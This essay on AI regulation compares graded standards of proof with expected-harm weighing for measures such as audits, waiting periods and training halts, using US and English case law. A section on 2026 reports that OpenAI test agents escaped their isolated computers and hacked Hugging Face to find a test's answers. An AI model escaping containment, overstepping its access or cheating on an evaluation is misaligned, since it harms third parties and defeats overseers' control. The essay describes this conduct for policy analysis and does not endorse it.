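# Restricting AI developers by strength of evidence or by size of stakes

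## Graded restrictions on AI developers and two ways to trigger them

A government worried about advanced AI can make developers report accidents, send in auditors, make developers wait before putting a new model to certain uses, or order them to stop training. These measures burden developers to very different degrees, so the government needs a way to decide when the harsher ones are warranted. One approach is to require stronger evidence for each harsher measure, much as courts require more proof to convict a suspect than to search a house. Another is to weigh how likely a harm is together with how bad it would be, so that a large enough danger can justify a harsh measure even when the evidence is weak. The two approaches lead to different decisions about dangers that would be enormous if real but are hard to prove. In 2026 the argument is mainly about one such danger, AI systems that build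 better AI systems.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems by writing code, running experiments and, increasingly, choosing which experiment comes next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which systems that get better at research act as extra researchers, and this larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. It is fast in software because a developer can put an improved model to work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips require factories and take years.

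Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues write as *r*. This measures the growth of the research workforce relative to the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps a constant pace if it is exactly 1, and speeds up for as long as it stays above 1. Using historical data on three subfields of AI research, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI systems took over all of the research, *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about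 five weeks.

It is very uncertain whether those conditions will hold. Experiments need computing power, and it is unclear whether they need proportionally more of it as models grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive such an acceleration. A single training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to set off a runaway loop, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

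Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. If that trend holds, by the time a regulator finishes an eight-month inquiry into one model, its successors will be able to handle tasks four times as long. Companies also use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders cannot see much of the relevant activity. The danger could therefore grow faster than anyone can prove it exists, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

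### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts worked on, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work or that do damage, and the measures will also have been needless if the danger never arrives. But waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

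The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and from software vulnerabilities. The evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Runaway automated research is one of these risks. The review recommends no particular policy, so the dilemma is common ground for people who disagree about what to do.

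It also gives some idea of how quickly the evidence changes. Using material published before December 2025, it concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The events of the following July did not refute that conclusion, because the company concerned regained control, but they made loss of control a much less theoretical concern.

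### The occasion: the summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated computers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the episode as a "warning shot". Earlier accounts had mentioned one or two agents, but an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

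Calls to slow down came from inside the industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress straight away in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because recursive self-improvement was starting to happen and the July incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Nobody was hurt in the incident and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, at a possible cost of hundreds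 of billions of dollars.

Washington's response so far has been mostly voluntary. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as non-binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. Amodei followed in November with an outline for legislation, which had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Some of the resistance concerns who proposed it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set the speed. If a public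 authority sets it instead, that authority needs a rule for doing so.

### The ladder

Here, a ladder is a set of measures against AI developers, ordered from least to most intrusive, and each measure is a rung. Four rungs are enough to compare the rules.

| Rung | What the developer must do | What it mainly loses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Tell the government when a model causes harm or gets past its limits | Staff time and a little secrecy |
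| Outside audit | Open models, records and working practices to independent examiners | Much more secrecy, and some freedom to run things unobserved |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time | Weeks or months of faster research |
| Halt in training | Stop training new models until the authority lifts the order | Its next product, and perhaps its position among rivals |

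A measure is more intrusive the more money and time it takes from a developer, the more it limits the developer's freedom and secrecy, and the harder it is to undo. Reporting is unintrusive by all of these criteria. It also supplies the evidence that an authority needs before it can judge harsher measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) urges governments to build reporting systems partly for this reason, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for tracking how much of AI research has been automated and how that affects human oversight.

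Audits range from occasional inspections to a nearly permanent presence inside the company. Anthropic has committed to the stronger kind, which gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The waiting period is the newest of the four ideas, and it targets the loop. In November Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The promise does not cover other uses, such as selling the model to customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a small, self-imposed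 version of the top rung. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), thinks that only a full stop would do, and compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

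The order of the rungs is a simplification. A two-week wait may well burden a developer less than a searching audit, because the wait ends, while examiners who learn a trade secret keep that knowledge. A year-long wait would be hard to distinguish from a halt. Harsh measures can also be temporary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with export controls, then restored access. The suspension restricted the use of finished models and not training, but the lost weeks could not be recovered.

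### The two rules

Anthropic points out in its June report that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The evidence rule and the stakes rule are two ways to specify the trigger.

Under the evidence rule, each restriction has its own fixed standard of proof, and more intrusive restrictions have higher standards. A standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be of a fact before acting on it. Suppose a regulator may demand a report on reasonable suspicion, order an audit on specific documented grounds, impose a waiting period if the danger is more likely real than not, and halt training only if the danger is nearly certain. An employee then tells the regulator, with nothing in writing, that a developer's new model has been tampering with the training of its successor. The regulator can demand a report and, if the report partly supports the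 story, order an audit. It cannot halt training on the employee's word alone, however terrible the consequences would be if the story were true.

The stakes rule permits a rung when the expected harm it averts (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) exceeds the rung's cost. Suppose the same employee tells the same unsupported story, and the regulator thinks it is probably false. If it is true, the fault could pass into every later model, while a short halt would only delay some of the developer's revenue. A small chance of such a large harm can outweigh that delay, and the regulator may then stop the training the same afternoon. But a regulator with perfect proof of a trivial fault could not order an expensive audit, because the audit would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

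The word "averts" matters in that definition because a halt by one developer averts little of the danger if its rivals carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts the industry's own complaint that no company can risk slowing down alone.

In terms of the evidence dilemma, a government that adopts the evidence rule accepts more of the risk of waiting, while one that adopts the stakes rule accepts more of the risk of acting needlessly. Under a combined rule, the regulator weighs expected harm but may not use the harsher rungs unless the evidence reaches a minimum, called the evidence floor. Public proposals often don't specify which rule they mean. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory testing at once and more aggressive regulation later if AI systems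 became more of a threat. "More of a threat" could mean that the danger is better proven or that it is larger.

### What "strong evidence" can mean

People who ask for strong evidence before a harsh measure may want any of three things, which do not always occur together.

They may want a high probability of harm, or they may want a large body of evidence behind the estimate, whatever it is. Evidence can meet one of these standards and fall well short of the other. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* are all above 1, so taken at face value they make acceleration after full automation look likely. But they come from limited data and simplified models, and a few new measurements could change them a lot. In the July incident, by contrast, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which gave investigators an unusually rich record of what happened. Even with that record,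 the likelihood of a catastrophe remains very uncertain.

Or they may want proof that outsiders can check. Anthropic's engineers may know how much of their research Claude now does, but a regulator who reads the 26% figure has to take it on trust. Some of the company's other figures rely on a Claude model to judge whether Claude had succeeded. Outside checking can change the known facts a good deal, as the jump in the reported number of attacking agents from one or two to roughly 700 suggests. It also has limits. After OpenAI and the independent investigators had published, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still listed things that OpenAI had not disclosed. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making promises about pace verifiable.

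A legislature that writes an evidence rule has to choose among these meanings and specify what the evidence must show, which is difficult. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line for it. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger, one of them said. A regulator can prove that a developer has crossed a precise threshold, such as a set share of research done by AI, without proving much about whether progress is about to accelerate out of control.

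The stakes rule avoids the threshold, but its multiplication uses only the probability and doesn't account for the strength of the evidence behind it. A 5% estimate based on years of incident records supports the same measures as a 5% estimate based on one expert's hunch.

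## The case for demanding stronger evidence at each step

Much of the evidence rule's appeal comes from American law, which sets a separate standard of proof for each of several things the state may do to a person.

### How American courts grade proof

A police officer in the United States may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and may pat that person down if the officer reasonably believes the person is armed. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). According to the National Constitution Center, the police in that case probably had too little evidence against three men to get a warrant, but frisked them and found concealed weapons on two. To search a house or make an arrest, police need probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that someone has committed a crime or that a search will turn up evidence of one.

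Long confinement requires stronger evidence. Texas committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals ten times between 1969 and 1975, three of them indefinitely. His mother then petitioned for another indefinite commitment. Two psychiatrists thought he was probably dangerous. Addington admitted that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state needs "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone indefinitely. This is a higher standard than the ordinary civil one, a preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

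A criminal conviction requires the strongest evidence. In the case that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but ruled against the boy anyway, because the state's statute required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that he more likely than not did it. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that the state should not lock up and stigmatise anyone for a crime while a reasonable doubt remains.

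The standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. The Supreme Court explained in *Addington* that the two sides in a dispute over money share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it. Justice Harlan reasoned in a separate opinion in *Winship* that nobody who judges a past event can be certain what happened, so some verdicts will be wrong. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones, so the right standard depends on which mistake is worse. Legal scholars have also expressed this idea as a formula.

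The standards also work in sequence. Weak evidence justified frisking Terry, a small intrusion, and the frisk produced the stronger evidence that led to his three-year prison sentence. The same sequence on the AI ladder keeps the evidence rule from preventing action, provided that the lower rungs exist and are easy to use.

Civil commitment is the closest of these cases to a halt in training. The Texas jury had to judge what Addington might do in future, not whether he had committed a particular act, with the help of experts whom the Court considered fallible. The state's purpose was to prevent harm and provide treatment, not to punish. Although the feared harm was violence, the Court set the standard of proof above the ordinary civil one. It did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatrists might never be able to meet that standard, and patients who badly needed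 treatment would then go without it. An AI regulator could make much the same objection to a demand for near-certainty that a model will cause a catastrophe. If a legislature requires proof that nobody could supply before the most intrusive step, it in effect prevents the regulator from ever taking that step.

### What judges think the standards mean

McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, tried to find out how much certainty these phrases stand for. In 1981 she sent a questionnaire to every active, senior and retired federal judge, asking them to rank nine phrases and state how much certainty each required, from 0 to 100%. She received 195 completed questionnaires, plus 60 letters from judges who preferred to comment. Between 153 and 175 judges put a number on each phrase.

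| Standard of proof | What it permits in the United States | Judges' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop | 30% |
| Probable cause | A search or an arrest | 45% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Judgment in an ordinary dispute over money | 55% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Indefinite commitment to a mental hospital | 75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% |

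On average, then, judges demand more certainty for more intrusive measures, and the steps are large. Individual answers varied widely, though, ranging from 10% to 90% for probable cause. Of the 171 judges who put a figure on reasonable doubt, 21 said 100%, which would make convictions nearly impossible if taken literally. One judge gave no figure for reasonable suspicion, saying they had "never heard of this one". The Supreme Court treats "probable cause" and "reasonable cause" as the same thing, but the judges put them about four points apart.

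Many of the letter writers objected to the whole exercise. Their most common complaint was that proof is a matter of quality, not quantity. One commented that a percentage is only a "multiplier" and that the judge does not know what to multiply it by, a point that a supporter of the stakes rule could use. McCauliff did not object to standards as such, but she thought that courts had too many, that several required the same level of proof, and that inventing more would only confuse the people who must apply them.

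Putting a number on the standard of proof can still change the outcome of a case. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016) describes a robbery trial in Washington, D.C., in which the only evidence against a juvenile was an eyewitness who rated their certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The trial judge found the juvenile guilty, but the appeals court reversed the decision by two votes to one. It relied partly on an earlier survey in which about a third of judges had equated reasonable doubt with 100% certainty, a third with 90 or 95%, and a third with 80%. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". That objection has some merit, since a witness's confidence is not the probability that the accused is guilty, but using numbers at least allowed the majority to explain how the evidence fell short.

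The survey suggests that a ladder of AI measures could work with three or four well-separated standards, but not if the statute expected officials to tell 60% certainty from 70%. It would also help to tie each step to findings that an official can write down, such as a confirmed escape from a test environment, and to rely less on phrases about confidence. A legislature might also set the standard for a halt somewhat higher than the one it wants applied. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge whose small survey McCauliff took as her model, defended the high criminal standard partly on the ground that some of the people applying it will lower it.

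### The benzene decision

In all of this, the standard of evidence rises with the severity of what the state wants to do to someone. Supporters of the stakes rule reply that the standard should fall as the danger grows. Courts have ruled against versions of that argument in two prominent cases.

The American example concerns benzene, an industrial chemical also present in petrol. By the mid-1970s, studies had tied it to leukaemia in workers with high exposures. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was thin, but its cancer policy presumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage. The new limit would have required about $266 million in capital spending and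 around $200 million in first-year running costs to lower the exposure of some 35,000 workers. In the refineries that produced benzene, the initial cost was about $82,000 for each worker protected.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter limit on workplace benzene exposure. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that the existing level posed a significant risk. Stevens thought that OSHA had not even tried to show this. He also worried that, because workplaces contain thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, regulating on the bare possibility of cancer would give the agency "unprecedented power over American industry". Congress had shown no wish to grant such power, and had refused even to let the Secretary of Labor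 shut down plants on his own authority in cases of imminent danger.

OSHA had to show that benzene at 10 parts per million probably posed a significant risk, not that it would probably kill anybody. The risk itself could be small. Stevens denied that this requirement put the agency in a "mathematical straitjacket". He suggested that a reasonable person might well regard one chance in a thousand of death as significant, though not one in a billion. OSHA could also err on the side of protection by using cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientific thought supported them.

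Applied to AI, the same test would let a regulator act on a 5% chance of disaster if good evidence supported the figure, but not if it was one expert's hunch. This version of the evidence rule is better than one that requires proof that the catastrophe will happen, because it doesn't dismiss dangers merely for being improbable. But it doesn't settle the hard cases, where the dispute is entirely about the probability.

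The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Only three other justices joined Stevens's reading of the statute, and one of them, Powell, did not join the part about the burden of proof. A fifth justice agreed only with the result, and four dissented. Stevens was also interpreting just one law. He noted that Congress sometimes makes the opponents of a rule prove that a substance is safe, and a legislature could likewise make AI developers prove that their systems are safe.

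The test still took hold. In a later brief, the U.S. Department of Justice described how the government applied it to cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust there had some biological effect, but the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce. The experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, both to protect the most susceptible and to gather the evidence for a proper assessment. The lower rungs of an AI ladder should work the same way. A year after the benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld strict limits on dust in the cotton industry that OSHA had set without weighing their costs against their benefits. American workplace law therefore ended up with an evidence threshold but no general duty to do the weighing that the stakes rule requires.

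### In re B

The English ruling concerned the Children Act 1989, under which a court may place a child in care if the child is likely to suffer significant harm. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, unanimously refused to let judges act on suspicion, even though this seems the strongest case for doing so, since the possible harm is terrible and the child can't protect herself. A judge must find the relevant facts on the balance of probabilities, the English name for the preponderance standard. As Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) summarised the result, only a proven past event can establish that future harm is likely.

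Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a disputed event either happened or did not, and that there is "no room for a finding that it might have happened". If the evidence falls short, the court must proceed as though the event never took place. It cannot remove a child because a 30% chance of abuse, multiplied by the severity of abuse, seems high enough to justify it. According to Garden Court Chambers, whose barristers argued for keeping the existing standard, a lower one would have led the state to intervene in many families without good reason.

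In the earlier example of the employee with an unsupported story, an AI regulator that followed *In re B* would have to disregard the alleged tampering unless it concluded that the story was more likely true than false. It could still make predictions, but only from established facts.

However, the ruling only partly supports the evidence rule, which makes the standard vary with the consequences for the developer. Baroness Hale, who gave the leading judgment, held that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should change the standard at all. She was clearing up confusion from earlier cases, in which, according to the LCCSA, a London association of criminal solicitors, remarks had suggested that the standard might vary with the gravity of the alleged misconduct or even with the consequences.

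English law deals with harshness differently. In *Re B (A Child)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered a care order that would lead to adoption, about the most drastic order a family court can make. The facts still had to be proved only to the ordinary civil standard, but the order itself needed a stronger justification, and several of the judges would allow it only where "nothing else will do". In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which McCauliff discusses, the US Supreme Court instead raised the standard of proof for a similar decision, requiring clear and convincing evidence before a state could permanently end parents' rights over their children.

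An AI statute could use either method. On the English model, a regulator would prove its facts to the same standard at every step, but before ordering a halt it would also have to show that an audit or a waiting period would not be enough. The American model fits the evidence rule better, and it has support from Robert Alexy's theory that graver interference with a right requires more certain premises. It also has an advantage for AI, because regulators may find the English test too easy to meet when the feared harm is extinction and every milder measure looks inadequate.

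### The call for evidence-based AI policy

Several prominent researchers have asked for something like the evidence rule for AI. In September 2024 California was debating SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, which the governor vetoed that month. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that researchers and policymakers disagreed about which risks mattered and whether they would materialise. Its 17 signatories, including Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, concluded that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

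That sentence takes the same form as the evidence rule, since it reserves the high standard for the policies that commit a government most. The signatories do not explain what makes a policy highly committal or how high the standard should be. As evidence, they favour studies of marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. They also point out that the American and European rules of the time selected models by the amount of computing power used in training, with "no solid evidence behind these numbers".

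The signatories' most useful proposal is a blueprint that would match conditions to policy responses ahead of time. A condition might be a specific capability in a model or a specific demonstrated harm. People who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks much easier could still agree on what a government should do if it does. The signatories proposed starting with a list of risks and a list of possible interventions, then matching the two. A government could then act on evidence of a capability before anyone gets hurt. The position has critics. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for example, sets it beside an investor's much blunter call to leave existing regulation alone until the marginal risks are understood.

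After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars, including Li, to advise the state. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no position on any bill, but they accept a noticeably wider range of evidence. Because the science of evaluating AI is not mature enough to require randomised trials, as medicine can, they also accept modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave, and comparisons with the history of other technologies. They acknowledge that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, and that experts disagree about how likely this is.

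They mostly recommend less restrictive measures, under the motto "trust but verify". They want developers to publish more about their safety practices and report harmful events after release, and they want the law to protect whistleblowers and the outside researchers who test models. They regard thresholds for such duties as imperfect but necessary, and want the state to be able to revise both the numbers and what is measured. None of these measures requires proof that a disaster is coming, and many are meant to help find out whether one is.

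In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors extended the argument in the journal *Science*. Bommasani told Stanford HAI, in an interview for *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), that the aim was to get evidence produced faster so that a lack of it does not paralyse policymakers. Governments could, for example, encourage companies to let outsiders test models before release and to publish the results along with how much time and access the testers had. Bommasani conceded that people have used calls for evidence to block regulation in other fields, and have presented partial evidence as if it showed that scientists knew nothing.

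Between 2024 and 2025, the group's emphasis moved from what governments should not do without evidence to how they should get it. The two positions work best together. But the statement, the California report and the interview all lack a standard for ordering a developer to stop training, so anyone who cites this group for or against a halt has to supply one.

### What fixed standards achieve

One reason for a government to commit to demanding stronger evidence at each step is that developers can then plan. A company that knows which findings trigger which measures can keep the records an auditor will want and tell its investors roughly what would stop a training run. Under the stakes rule, it would have to guess how large a catastrophe the regulator has in mind. If an official revises the estimated damage from a billion dollars to a trillion, a halt becomes justifiable at a thousandth of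 the previous probability, although nothing about the company has changed.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to treat companies equally. Two developers with identical records could get different orders because one official is a pessimist and the other an optimist. Fixed standards narrow this problem because the officials are then disagreeing about a record that both can read, and a superior or a court can compare their decisions. Some inconsistency would remain, given how differently federal judges understood probable cause.

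Courts can also review a finding of fact much better than a forecast. OSHA explained its benzene limit in 184 pages, and the justices could read them and see that much of the explanation concerned exposures well above 10 parts per million and that the finding OSHA needed was missing. It is hard to imagine judges doing the same with a regulator's estimate that runaway automated research has a 2% chance of ending in disaster. They would have no way to tell whether the figure should have been 0.2%, and would probably either defer to the regulator or strike down everything.

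Requiring evidence also guards against pretext, which is a more political worry. A government that dislikes a company, or wants to help its rival, can always describe a catastrophe, and so can the rival. Some critics already object to a leading developer's proposals for pacing the whole industry, and if vivid scenarios were enough to justify restrictions, every competitor would have a reason to supply them. An evidence requirement forces the authority to point to something that the company has done or that its model can do. This protection is weakest at the lowest step, because reasonable suspicion is easy to assert. The National Constitution Center notes that stop and frisk remains controversial. A hostile regulator could still pester a developer with demands for reports, but it could not so easily shut the developer down, which is where pretext would do the most damage.

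A regulator that must prove its case also has a reason to look for evidence. In the benzene case, OSHA's policy presumed that every level of exposure was dangerous, so the agency had nothing to gain from finding out what happened at 10 parts per million. When it invited comments on its proposal, it asked only whether industry could get down to 1. A government that may halt training because it fears a bad outcome might likewise never build the inspection teams or hire the engineers it would need to find out whether the fear was justified.

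This last argument has a weakness, because most of the evidence about a new model is inside the company that built it. A developer that knows the state must prove everything may decide to record less, and an evidence rule alone would give the most freedom to the developers that hide the most. The rule therefore needs some duties that apply to every large developer, whether or not it is under suspicion, such as incident reporting. It also needs to protect employees who report problems, and it may need to shift the burden of proof to companies that refuse to open their records.

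### Whether a company deserves so much protection

An obvious objection to the analogy with criminal law is that an AI developer has less to lose than a criminal defendant. Reasonable doubt protects people from prison and disgrace, whereas a company that has to postpone a training run loses money and perhaps its lead over competitors. In *Addington*, the Court assigned disputes over money the lowest of its three standards of proof because society has little interest in which side wins them. It is unclear why an AI developer should get a higher standard.

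In general it should not, and defenders of the evidence rule do better to concede this than to press the analogy. The near-certainty required in a criminal trial belongs on the ladder only if a statute threatens executives with prison. For a measure that costs mainly money, the benzene decision is the better guide. The companies in that case stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars, though no one's liberty was at stake, and Stevens still required the government to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. That puts the standard for a halt at around 55% on the judges' scale, and the government would have to show to that standard that a serious risk exists, not that a catastrophe will happen.

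The concession lowers the standard of proof at each step, but more severe measures still require stronger evidence. A demand for a report takes a developer's staff a few days to meet, and it would be odd to require as much proof for that as for closing a laboratory, whoever owns it. Some measures may also warrant slightly more proof than the civil minimum. American courts often require clear and convincing evidence when one party accuses another of fraud, because the accusation can ruin a reputation. A public finding that a developer had concealed a dangerous model would be a similar accusation.

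Reversibility matters too. In *Addington*, the Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt partly because doctors and relatives would keep watching the patient and could correct a mistaken commitment. Regulators can lift a mistaken halt, but they can't restore the lost time, and a company with close competitors may not recover its position. The halt would also harm the company's employees and customers, and any patients who would have had a new drug sooner. These people have done nothing wrong, and they would not be represented at the hearing.

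These replies do not answer a stronger form of the objection. The Court gave Addington a higher standard of proof because a mistake would injure him far more than it could injure the state. With a model that might escape its developer's control, the imbalance is reversed. Halting training needlessly would hurt one company and those who depend on it, while mistakenly letting it continue could hurt everyone. Applied consistently, the Court's reasoning would push the standard for an AI company below the ordinary civil standard.

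## The case for acting on weaker evidence when more is at stake

Under American negligence law, the larger the possible loss, the lower the probability of harm that obliges a business to act. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a case about a sunken barge.

### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944, a tug crew was moving barges among the crowded piers of New York Harbor. Two men readjusted the lines holding a row of six barges, and soon afterwards the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller broke a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

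In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended. Judge Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B < P × L. Hand put no figures on these. He wrote that a storm or a crowded harbour raised the danger, but that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

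Dividing both sides by L shows that a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds B/L. Suppose that a waiting period costs a developer $3 billion and would prevent a $300 billion disaster, roughly the scale of the hijacked-internet scenario that worries Dario Amodei. The wait is justified if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. If the wait had an even chance of preventing the disaster, the threshold would be 2%. If the loss were $30 trillion and the wait were certain to prevent it, the threshold would fall to 0.01%.

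Standards of proof come from similar arithmetic. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury that wants to minimise expected harm should convict only when it is at least 90% sure, which was the average answer in McCauliff's survey of judges. If wrongly letting a developer continue is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping it, the threshold for stopping it is 10%. This is probably the best argument for the stakes rule, because a fixed standard for each level of restriction accounts for the burden on the developer but treats the danger as if it were always the same size.

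The barge case has limits as a precedent for AI regulation. Hand was dividing damages after an accident, whereas an AI regulator would be giving orders before one. The court also had ordinary evidence that the harbour was busy and the attendant absent, so the facts behind the risk were well established, even though the probability of an accident may have been low. Hand later used similar reasoning in *Dennis v. United States*, a case about jailing Communist leaders that critics of the stakes rule often cite.

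### Leaded petrol

The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a danger for which the evidence was much less certain. American refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 because it made engines more efficient. By the 1970s car exhausts accounted for about 90% of the lead in the country's air. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in high concentrations, but nobody could isolate the effect of the lead from petrol, because people also absorbed lead from food and small children absorbed it from old paint.

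The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. It had found "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children. The law let it control fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The additive manufacturers replied that this wording required proof of actual harm, and one of them, Ethyl, argued that the harm at least had to be probable.

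The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger consists of "reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity", so a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a great risk of a small one. He relied on a 1975 case about a company that discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several communities with drinking water. It was plausible but unproved that swallowing the waste caused cancer, and the judges still ordered the company to stop because cancer is such a serious harm. Wright concluded that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this means a harm ten times as large requires only a tenth of the probability.

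Ethyl had also objected that communities know from experience what plagues and hurricanes do, whereas nobody had seen a disaster caused by lead from vehicle exhaust. The majority answered that there are never past disasters to cite for an unprecedented threat, and that Congress had meant the agency to act before the first one. An AI regulator could make the same argument about runaway automated research.

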